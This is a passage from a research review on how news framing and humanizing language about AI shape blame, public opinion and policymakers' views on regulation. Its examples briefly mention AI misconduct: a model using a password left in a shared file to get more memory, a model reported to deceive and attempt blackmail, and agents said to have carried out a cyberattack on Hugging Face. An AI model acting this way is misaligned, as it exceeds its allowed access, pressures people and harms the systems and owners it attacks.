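These experiments varied the claims made about Corion as well as the wording. The comparison groups also read a fairly humanizing text, because every participant learned that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues stopped. A plain description of office software might have produced a larger contrast. The policy questions did not cover liability, so the experiments cannot test whether humanizing an AI protects its maker.

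Research on robots gives the threat prediction somewhat more support. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research. In an experiment by Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, people watched a video of either a humanlike android or a more mechanical humanoid robot. They found the android more threatening if they had heard that such robots could outperform humans, but not if they had heard nothing about the robots' abilities. A human appearance may therefore matter most when people already think the machine is powerful. However, seeing a humanlike robot is different from reading a humanizing description in a newspaper, and people who oppose robotics research don't necessarily want regulation.

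### Who gets the blame

Small changes in grammar can affect how people assign blame. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, some people read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and set a tablecloth on fire, and others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage. A later study replicated the result.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether grammar could similarly move blame from a company to its AI. In the study, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated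 by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

Petersen and Almor report that the agent version led students with little experience of AI to blame the AI more, and led students in general to blame the company less. However, the average ratings show almost no difference:

| Responsibility of | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
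| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average is even slightly higher in the agent version. Petersen and Almor caution that averages are a poor guide here because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. But the medians barely differ either. They are 72 and 71 for the company, and 50 in both versions for the AI.

The reported effects come from a statistical model in which the effect of wording can vary with a student's experience with AI. According to the paper, the agent version reduced blame of the company at every level of experience, and most among the more experienced students. That would require the coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience to have the same sign, but the published test statistics have opposite signs (−2.01 and +2.42). If the researchers coded this model like the one for the AI, the agent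 version increased blame of the company among the least experienced students and reduced it only among the more experienced. Such opposite effects would also explain why the averages hardly differ.

The result for inexperienced students and the AI is more coherent but fragile (p = 0.032). "Experienced" is relative, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. The two versions also differ in content as well as grammar. Only the agent version says that anyone "made an error", and only the instrument version says that the system relied on the company's data.

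Hou and colleagues found no effect of humanizing language on responsibility, but their participants read general articles about AI and then ranked the responsible parties in new scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Petersen and Almor's students judged the incident they had just read about. Wording could affect how people picture one accident without changing whom they blame for the next. Reading a news story about a particular accident is more like Petersen and Almor's task, so their question is worth testing in a larger experiment.

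People who see more of a mind in an AI tend to blame it more. Across several scenarios, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people assigned an average of about 40 percent of the responsibility to the programmer, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and only 8 percent to the AI. People who attributed more agency or feeling to the AI gave it a larger share (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and gave the company a somewhat smaller one (−0.19 and −0.23). As in the rankings by Hou and colleagues, more blame for the AI meant less blame for someone else, whereas the students who read about Dr. A.I. could hold both the AI and the company fully responsible.

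None of these studies measured views on liability law. Someone who blames an AI may still want its maker to pay, and courts don't have to follow readers' intuitions. Petersen and Almor point out that companies have already tried to deny legal responsibility for what their chatbots told customers. Air Canada lost a case in which it made this argument.

### Perceived risk, trust and support for bans

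The threat and trust predictions both assume that people's general view of AI affects the rules they want. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined this link using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and region.

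Respondents leaned toward regulation. On scales from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing AI development and 4.7 for banning some advanced forms of AI, such as systems smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues then estimated how support varied with perceived risk and three kinds of trust, holding the others and a set of demographic traits constant:

| | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
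|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05* |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

*Not significant at the 5 percent level.

The coefficients are in standard deviations, and perceived risk is clearly the strongest predictor of both policies.

These figures suggest that humanizing a model would increase support for restrictions if it made the model seem dangerous, and reduce support if it made the model seem trustworthy. But Bullock and colleagues did not include mind attribution in this analysis, so it covers only how perceived danger and trust relate to support, not whether humanizing a model affects either one.

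It also doesn't show that the second half is causal, as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, since a dislike of technology companies could explain both the worry and the support for a ban. The direction of a relationship can also depend on what researchers hold constant. In this survey, which measured trust in government with a single question, people who reported more trust were less likely to support a slowdown (correlation −0.28). They also tended to trust AI and its makers. When Bullock and colleagues held the other attitudes constant, the relationship became slightly positive (+0.08).

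The Corion experiments help to show how much a causal link could matter. In the largest one, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58, similar to the 0.64 between perceived risk and support for bans in the AIMS survey. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations. If the whole correlation were causal, support for bans should have risen by about

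0.11 × 0.58 = 0.06 standard deviations.

Even an experiment with 1,451 people cannot reliably distinguish an effect that small from zero, so finding no effect on support for bans doesn't prove that perceived danger is irrelevant to people's policy views. It does suggest that a description has to make AI seem much more dangerous before many people change their minds about the law.

### Warmer metaphors

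Americans increasingly described AI in human terms as companies brought chatbots to a mass audience. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 people a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, with gaps in four months. The most common metaphors compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine.

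The researchers used AnthroScore to classify each metaphor as human-like or not, and compared its meaning with lists of words for warmth and competence. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. Average warmth rose by 41 percent, but this was a small change in absolute terms because the monthly averages were close to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Average competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons with friends, teachers and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer.

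People who described AI with metaphors that were warmer or implied more competence trusted it more and were more willing to use it. How human-like the metaphor was mattered less. The small group who called AI a thief described it as a person but trusted it less than others did. The kind of person a metaphor suggests may therefore matter more than whether it suggests a person.

Even combined with the AIMS survey, these results don't show that warmer metaphors reduce support for regulation by increasing trust. The link between metaphors and trust is a correlation, and so is the link between trust and support for regulation. Cheng and colleagues did not ask about regulation, and they surveyed different people each month while chatbot use was spreading. How often people used AI tools was the strongest predictor of trust, so experience with chatbots could have produced both the trust and the warmer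 metaphors.

Metaphors might affect which policy people choose rather than how much regulation they want. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" preferred rehabilitation to punishment more often than people who read about it as a "beast". By analogy, a reader who thinks of an AI as a thief might want copyright law, while one who thinks of it as a child might want closer supervision. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

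### Accountability and the case for human words

Some critics of humanizing language worry less about public opinion than about who is held responsible for harm. In May 2026, Brookings argued that using the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a law confuses a system producing an output with a person or institution choosing to act on it. Someone also chose the training data, the system's objective and the threshold at which it flags a case. If the law leaves those people out, a regulator may not know whom to hold accountable.

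Brookings proposes that laws use verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for AI systems, and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effects. A rule could name the contractor that uses a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of using the phrase "AI verifies identity". This is good drafting advice even if news that humanizes AI has no effect on voters, because officials and courts have to apply the exact words of a law.

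In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that human language in the news helps AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do and by making the product seem responsible for harm. They recommend writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "changed its mind". EPIC has also published a model bill that treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for the harm they cause. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's low estimate of what AI can do has dated quickly, but the case for liability doesn't depend on it, since capable products can be dangerous too.

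Their claim that humanizing headlines help companies is less certain. One headline they criticize says that a new model "Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". Readers might blame the model instead of its developer, but they might also want the government to stop the developer from releasing it. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, articles that included research on a model attempting blackmail made people less confident in safety testing, which is unlikely to help AI companies.

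One can also defend human words as accurate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can often predict what a complicated system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. He called this the intentional stance. A chess player facing a computer asks what it is trying to do, because working through its code would take far too long. Taking this stance does not require believing that the computer has experiences.

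If the logs from the server incident showed that the model tried three other routes before it found the password, "The model was looking for more memory" would be a short and accurate description. Engineers could infer from it that cancelling one password may not be enough, which they couldn't infer from "A data-cleaning job ran on a second server". Even Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call chatbot outputs "sycophantic", a human word that would take a sentence or two to replace.

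The phrase "got tired of its cramped quarters" has no such defense, because calling the model bored would not help anyone predict what it does next. And a sentence can describe a model's behavior in human terms without leaving out the company: "The model went looking for more memory and used a password that the company had left in a shared file." Petersen and Almor's experiment can't show whether readers of that sentence would blame the company less, because their instrument version made the AI less of an agent and also made the company more prominent. Researchers could test the critics' main claim by varying the two separately and asking readers who should pay for the damage.

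## Are policymakers moved by the same framings?

The experiments described above tested members of the public, not the officials who write the rules. No experiment found so far has given officials the same AI news in alarming and neutral versions and then asked what rules they support. The closest one showed that stories about AI drew state legislators' attention about as well as expert information did. Other studies track what politicians say or believe about AI over time.

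News coverage could affect policy by three routes. Suppose three legislators come across the fearful article about the server:

- One becomes more worried about AI and decides to support mandatory safety tests. The article has persuaded her.
- Another already favored the tests, but the article gives him a reason to hold a hearing this month instead of next year. This is agenda-setting, in which coverage affects what officials work on.
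- The last considers the incident trivial but expects it to have frightened voters, and supports the tests to satisfy them.

All three legislators may vote for the same bill, so a researcher can't tell from their votes how the article affected each of them. The researcher would have to measure the first legislator's opinions, the second's priorities and the third's beliefs about voters.

### Which emails do legislators open?

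For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar in December 2021. The messages contained a narrative, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one stressing the ethical implications of AI and the other stressing technological competition.

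*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the narratives, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The expert messages came with fact sheets.

The researchers recorded whether anyone at the office clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of the control offices had engaged (an invented figure), the rate would have been 12.8 percent for offices sent expert information and 13.4 percent for those sent narratives.

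Legislators' offices engaged with ethical messages as much as with economic ones, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

Schiff and Schiff describe the narratives as "persuasive", but they measured attention. A legislator might click on the story of Robert Williams because she wants to ban facial recognition, wants to defend it, or is curious. An aide may have clicked without telling her. The control message linked to the think tank's website, which may have been less interesting to click on than a story or a fact sheet.

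Stories can also reduce legislators' support for the policy they are meant to promote. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found this effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations, in a study of state legislators' responses to messages about public investment in childcare. Childcare is more familiar than AI, and legislators may have firmer views on it, but the result is a good reason not to treat a click as agreement.

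The AI experiment also provides little evidence about emotion. A story about a wrongful arrest may make readers angry, and one about a race with China may make them anxious, but the researchers didn't vary the tone of the stories or ask how participants felt. The narratives and the fact sheets also contained different information.

### When does Congress talk about AI?

Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether politicians take up AI as an issue when the public does, and whether they focus on the same aspects. He collected texts from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, to represent the public; 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress; and 5,773 New York Times articles mentioning AI.

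Keyword lists sorted the texts into three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (matters such as bias, rights and safety) and competition (rivalry with other countries, above all China). A text could fit more than one frame.

A simple correlation between the weekly counts would be misleading, because any two series that grow over the same three years will rise together. Schiff therefore fitted equations of the form

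Congress = a + b × public + n,

where "Congress" and "public" are the numbers of messages in the same week and n is the remainder. The remainder follows a model called ARIMA, which accounts for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. The coefficient b then shows whether Congress posts more than its own past would suggest in weeks when the public is unusually active.

The table gives the results for an increase of one standard deviation in public tweets or newspaper articles:

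| Rise in attention | Extra tweets from Congress per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public, all AI | 1.49 | 0.003 |
| Public, innovation | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Public, ethics | 0.26 | 0.149 |
| Public, competition | 0.03 | 0.733 |
| New York Times, all AI | 0.87 | 0.024 |
| New York Times, innovation | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| New York Times, ethics | 0.27 | 0.079 |
| New York Times, competition | 0.03 | 0.736 |

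Schiff reports the first of these as a 22 percent increase over a weekly average of 6.66 tweets. But his total of 1,477 tweets over three years works out to about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase about 16 percent.

The equation compares messages from the same week, so it can't show who moved first. A product launch could prompt messages from the public, the press and Congress at the same time. Schiff also used vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three. A surge in public messages still preceded a rise in messages from Congress, but not the other way round. The newspaper's apparent influence on Congress was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. The autoregression is better evidence of direction, though an outside event that reached Twitter users a week before it reached Congress would produce the same pattern.

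Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress when it discusses AI in general or its economic side, but not when it discusses ethics. The evidence for the ethics part is weak. The ethics estimate is not significant, but it is only 0.20 tweets a week below the innovation estimate. The standard error of that gap is about 0.26, by a rough calculation from the p-values, so chance could easily explain the difference.

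The share of Congress's AI messages that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half during the period, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress apparently got their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the people who post under #AI, perhaps from experts, advocacy groups or the press. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) similarly concludes that the public did little to shape concrete policy proposals, which came mostly from experts.

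These frames are topics, and any of them can carry any emotion. A tweet about AI and economic growth can express delight or alarm. One keyword was enough to place an article under a frame, so about 90 percent of the newspaper articles fell under innovation and 68 percent under each of the other two. The study therefore provides evidence about how much politicians discuss AI and which aspects they mention, but it does not test whether fearful coverage influences them more than hopeful coverage.

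Local news may influence state legislators less than politicians and the public do. *Bottom Up?* examined more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to find out who pays attention to an issue before state legislators do. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), legislators responded to national politicians and to people in their own states, especially politically engaged partisans. PoliSciData's summary of the study for students reports a more moderate effect of regional media. The research covers policy issues in general, but it suggests that an article about AI may reach state legislators mainly through the people who react to it.

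### Have officials changed their minds?

Local officials became much more favorable to regulation after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
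| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point increase in support for regulation is nearly three times the largest effect that Battiston and colleagues found when they showed the public a pessimistic political statement. A year of news is far more exposure than three paragraphs, so coverage could have contributed a good deal. But the survey had no comparison group of officials who missed the news. By 2023, many officials had presumably also tried a chatbot, heard from constituents or watched other governments start work on AI laws. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

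The survey also shows why worry about AI does not translate directly into support for particular rules. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar benefits and harms, but Democrats were consistently more favorable to regulation. A frightening article might raise both parties' estimates of the danger without narrowing their disagreement over regulation.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. This is the clearest case so far of an existential-risk narrative apparently affecting policy. However, it is an interpretation of one country's policy, and AI itself was changing fast at the time, so we cannot know what Britain would have done if the same models had arrived with calmer publicity.

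An experiment in the European Union and the United States comes closer to testing which risks make people want rules. Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* draws on 1,375 people, including policymakers, their advisers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public. Interviews with 65 AI experts and government officials helped her design the experiment. The other 1,310 participants each read about one randomly chosen kind of risk: disinformation, job loss or harm to children online.

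Disinformation and online child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more, so their support may have had less room to increase. Political affiliation, gender and familiarity with AI were strong predictors of support. Since every participant read about some risk, the experiment shows only how the risks compare with one another.

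The abstract reports no difference between officials and the public. The experiment may not have been suited to finding one, because the officials whose number the abstract gives took part in interviews. The Geneva Graduate Institute's profile of the researcher, *Kulani Abendroth-Dias*, lists the resulting 2024 thesis as a study of "public attitudes". It would be a mistake to cite the total of 1,375 as a large experiment on policymakers.

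Surveys of technical experts are a poor substitute for surveys of policymakers. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students, most of them technology workers, who had just finished a graduate course on AI. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. In the study's statistical model, people who expected AI to bring benefits supported its use more, but this expectation did not affect their support for governing it. This fits the weak effect of hopeful articles on support for regulation. However, 52 percent of the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may have more in common with newspaper readers than with engineers.

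One reason for the lack of experiments on tone is that few officials answer surveys. When Schiff and Schiff sent a questionnaire after their emails, 129 of 7,355 state legislators took part, or about 2 percent. Suppose a researcher split those 129 into two groups, gave one group a fearful version of an article and the other a calm version, and found that half of each group supported a bill. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −17 to +17 percentage points.

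A researcher would need about 1,750 legislators, nearly a quarter of all those in the country, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 6.7 points, the size that Battiston and colleagues found in the public. Recording clicks from thousands of offices is much easier, which is probably why the best experiment on officials measures attention. Researchers could test whether tone affects attention by sending half the offices a fearful account of a real incident and half a calm one with the same facts, then comparing clicks. Measuring persuasion would still require the officials' opinions or their later actions on a bill.

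### How do frames fare inside a legislature?

A frame that draws attention can still divide legislators when they vote on a bill. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines the questionnaire with a study of four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

In the questionnaire, 73 percent of legislators agreed that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. Sixty-five percent of legislators said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. The parties differed much more over how to regulate. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The exact figures are uncertain because so few legislators responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

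The laws show a similar split. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents called the problem speculative or nonexistent. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency, saying that "we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

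In 2019, both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition, in which race was one concern among several, won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

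Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to pose a new problem, such as a lack of transparency, than when it seems to worsen an old one that already divides the parties. That is plausible, but the bills also differed in ways other than framing. The Idaho bill lost a demanding requirement along with its argument about bias, and the Illinois amendment added a burden for employers. In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill and no academics testified on it, while six academics supported the facial recognition bill. A Republican could have voted differently on these bills without being influenced by the framing.

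The story of Robert Williams could easily follow the same course. It might interest both parties as a story about a faulty machine, then divide them if the resulting bill is about race and policing.

The Idaho hearing also suggests that the arguments in a political speech may not be what persuaded the speaker. The sponsor wanted the bill both before and after he changed his argument. Similarly, a senator who quotes a frightening newspaper story at a hearing may have drafted the bill months earlier and asked an aide to find an example. The quotation shows that the senator found the story useful. Evidence of persuasion would be a change in the senator's position after the story appeared, preferably with no such change among similar senators who had not seen it.

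Critics of AI laws sometimes don't show that alarming coverage influenced lawmakers. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt argues that a "fear-driven narrative" surrounded AI and recent elections, although AI-generated content had little impact on them, and urges lawmakers not to ban political deepfakes. He may be right that the fears were exaggerated, but that would not show why a lawmaker voted for a ban. A lawmaker could support one because they dislike faked speeches in general.

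### Do officials respond to what voters seem to feel?

Many campaigners try to influence policymakers through voters. Trippenbach and colleagues justify mobilizing the public partly by arguing that policymakers in democracies respond to public opinion. The AI Policy Institute states this strategy more explicitly in its *Poll*, describing its mission as channeling "how Americans feel about artificial intelligence" and pressing lawmakers to act. It reasons that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because a strong majority of voters want them to.

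The main weakness of this argument, which the institute acknowledges, is that voters care more about other issues. Jain's poll found the same. A legislator can safely ignore an opinion that most people hold but few vote on, unless a company or a colleague makes that risky.

Schiff's finding that public messages precede congressional ones is consistent with this route, since politicians may post about AI because they think voters want them to. It is equally consistent with politicians learning about AI from Twitter. None of the studies asked officials what they thought their constituents felt. Party leaders can also influence voters.

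Officials could also be wrong about voters. People who post under #AI are not typical voters, and neither are the engaged partisans whom state legislators follow most closely. Schiff used newspaper coverage partly as a stand-in for the national mood, and a busy legislator may do the same. If so, a series of frightening articles could lead to a new law by convincing legislators that the public was afraid, even if most readers were unmoved.

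## Do the effects last outside the experiment?

Experiments that give people one text and question them minutes later reveal little about whether months of frightening coverage frighten voters. People who follow the news hear about AI repeatedly, from reporters and politicians who disagree with one another, and can stop reading at any time. No AI experiment found so far reproduces those conditions. The 2026 opinion polls can't isolate the effect of coverage either, because news coverage, events and people's own experience of AI all changed together.

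### From one article to months of news

The effect of a single article probably fades. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this for other political subjects in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) by giving people opposing messages either together or some time apart. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people leaned toward the later one because the effect of the first had worn off. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

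The order and timing of AI news may therefore matter as much as its overall balance. An experiment in which people read a hopeful and an alarming text together represents one balanced article fairly well, but it poorly represents what happens when someone sees a warning on Monday and a politician's dismissal of it on Tuesday.

Framing may also change people's opinions without changing what they do. *Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis of political framing experiments by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behavior. The petition results from Battiston and colleagues fit this pattern.

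Experimenters also choose what participants read, while people normally choose their own articles. Battiston and colleagues found that one-sided statements mostly affected people who already held the opposite view. Those people seem the least likely to choose such an article. An experiment could therefore overstate the article's effect on its usual audience, although people who choose an article may also read it more attentively.

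Small effects could still build up. Suppose that an alarming article raises support for regulation by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, about what Palm and colleagues found, and that half of any effect survives from one week to the next. Four weeks after a single article, only about 0.01 points would remain. But someone who read one such article every week would approach an increase, measured just after each article, of

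0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points.

If 90 percent of the effect survived each week, the same calculation would give 2 points, which is enormous on a seven-point scale. But the survival rates are invented. Researchers have repeatedly measured the immediate effect of AI news, but the long-run effect depends at least as much on how quickly that effect fades. The calculation also assumes that the tenth article persuades as well as the first, though by then most readers will know the argument.

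### People who follow technology news

Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, come closer to everyday news use. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) went back to the 1,936 American adults from the March 2020 experiment that used single sentences and film villains. About six months after that experiment, 1,205 of them answered the same questions about support for AI, scored from 0 to 4.

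People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points (7.5 percent of the scale) more favorable to AI than people who rarely followed it, after adjustment for their first answers, politics, education and other traits. News at the time was fairly positive, with 55 percent of 114 stories from major American outlets presenting AI as social progress and 33 percent presenting it as a Pandora's box of dangers. The result fits what Chong and Druckman call the loudness hypothesis, in which the frame people encounter most often tends to influence opinion most.

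The survey doesn't show that following technology news changed people's views of AI. Nobody was assigned to follow the news, and someone growing more enthusiastic about technology may both read more about it and come to like AI more. Adjusting for people's first answers accounts for the enthusiasm they already had, but not for enthusiasm they developed afterward. The survey also asked about technology news in general, and 38 percent of the original respondents did not answer the second time.

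The simple explanation is less convincing because, among people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology, following the news had no relationship with changing opinions (a coefficient of −0.01). Perhaps news affects opinions only when people also talk about technology. Following technology news, watching science fiction and talking about gadgets may instead all be signs of the same enthusiasm, but that doesn't fit well with the finding that science fiction fans who often talked about technology became less favorable to AI. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than benign ones.

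Respondents' views didn't simply mirror the news either. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 13 percent mentioned dangers and 9 percent mentioned progress, whereas the coverage mentioned progress more often than dangers.

The paper does not report a second comparison of the experiment's randomly assigned groups in the autumn, which would have shown whether a single hopeful or alarming sentence still had an effect after six months.

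### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Americans heard an alarming account of AI and a dismissive one within days of each other. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives two of his reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors, and the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his call.

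Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that President Trump replied on Sunday that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. On Monday he posted that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. This made an argument about technology partisan in a familiar way.

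Television networks led with the warnings. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) quotes their opening lines, but the commentary accuses the networks of spreading panic, so its examples may have been chosen for their drama. On September 14, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and reported that developers wanted a slowdown because humanity was at risk. The next evening, David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with Trump's rejection of the "new and dire warnings". He also cited a former AI researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

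The two broadcasts show why it is hard to separate tone from information, though they are too few to show how the networks covered the story as a whole. "Doomsday warning!" is an emotional opening, but three rival executives asking to slow their own industry would be startling news in any wording.

Trump's position was also less fixed than his posts suggested. By early October, he had announced that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to safety principles, including independent audits, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The agreements set no penalties for breaking them.

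### Have the parties divided over AI?

Trump's posts were a party cue, a signal from a political leader about which opinion belongs to which side. Such a cue might matter more than whether a message comes from a scientist or a news article, which made almost no difference in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a test in a representative American survey, described in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They randomly varied the content and source of media messages about racial bias, automation and language models, then measured support for AI regulation. Their abstract gives no results.

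In June 2025, AI did not yet seem to be a partisan subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study in which a national sample of American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Their views of AI differed less by party, however, and the lead author, Dror Walter, said that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which Democrats and Republicans had almost identical views of AI's risks to society.

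That is less clearly true now. Two surveys from early 2026 found large differences between the parties: the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So did three polls taken after Trump's posts: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), an AP-NORC survey described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters.

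| Survey | Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 38% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
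| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (商傳媒) | Early October 2026 | Want stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |

The gap in concern was already 21 points in March, six months before the "hoax" posts, so those posts did not create it. But Trump had opposed AI regulation long before the posts, and his earlier statements may have contributed to the gap. The questions also differ too much to show exactly when the parties' views diverged.

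The parties have also switched positions on AI. In the 2020 panel, Republicans were slightly less favorable to AI than Democrats, and the gap grew over the following six months. By 2026, Democrats were the more worried party. Nothing about the technology obviously requires either party to be more worried, which is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that people partly follow their leaders.

AI may still divide Americans less than climate change does. The 2025 study's questions were about scientists rather than danger, and nobody seems to have repeated its comparison since Trump's posts. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

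Most Republicans also still wanted stricter regulation in October despite Trump's posts, though support might have been higher without them. To find out, a researcher would need to show some randomly chosen Republicans the warning with his reply and others the same warning without it.

The executives who gave the warnings are a different sort of source, and not an obviously persuasive one. In September, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second of its two AI polls that year. Yet only 26 percent thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, according to a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). People may distrust executives in general but find a warning more believable when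 it could cost the speaker money.

### Did the coverage change opinion?

Polls from 2026 give very different answers about how many Americans fear that AI could destroy humanity:

| Poll | Date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | May 29–June 3 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% |
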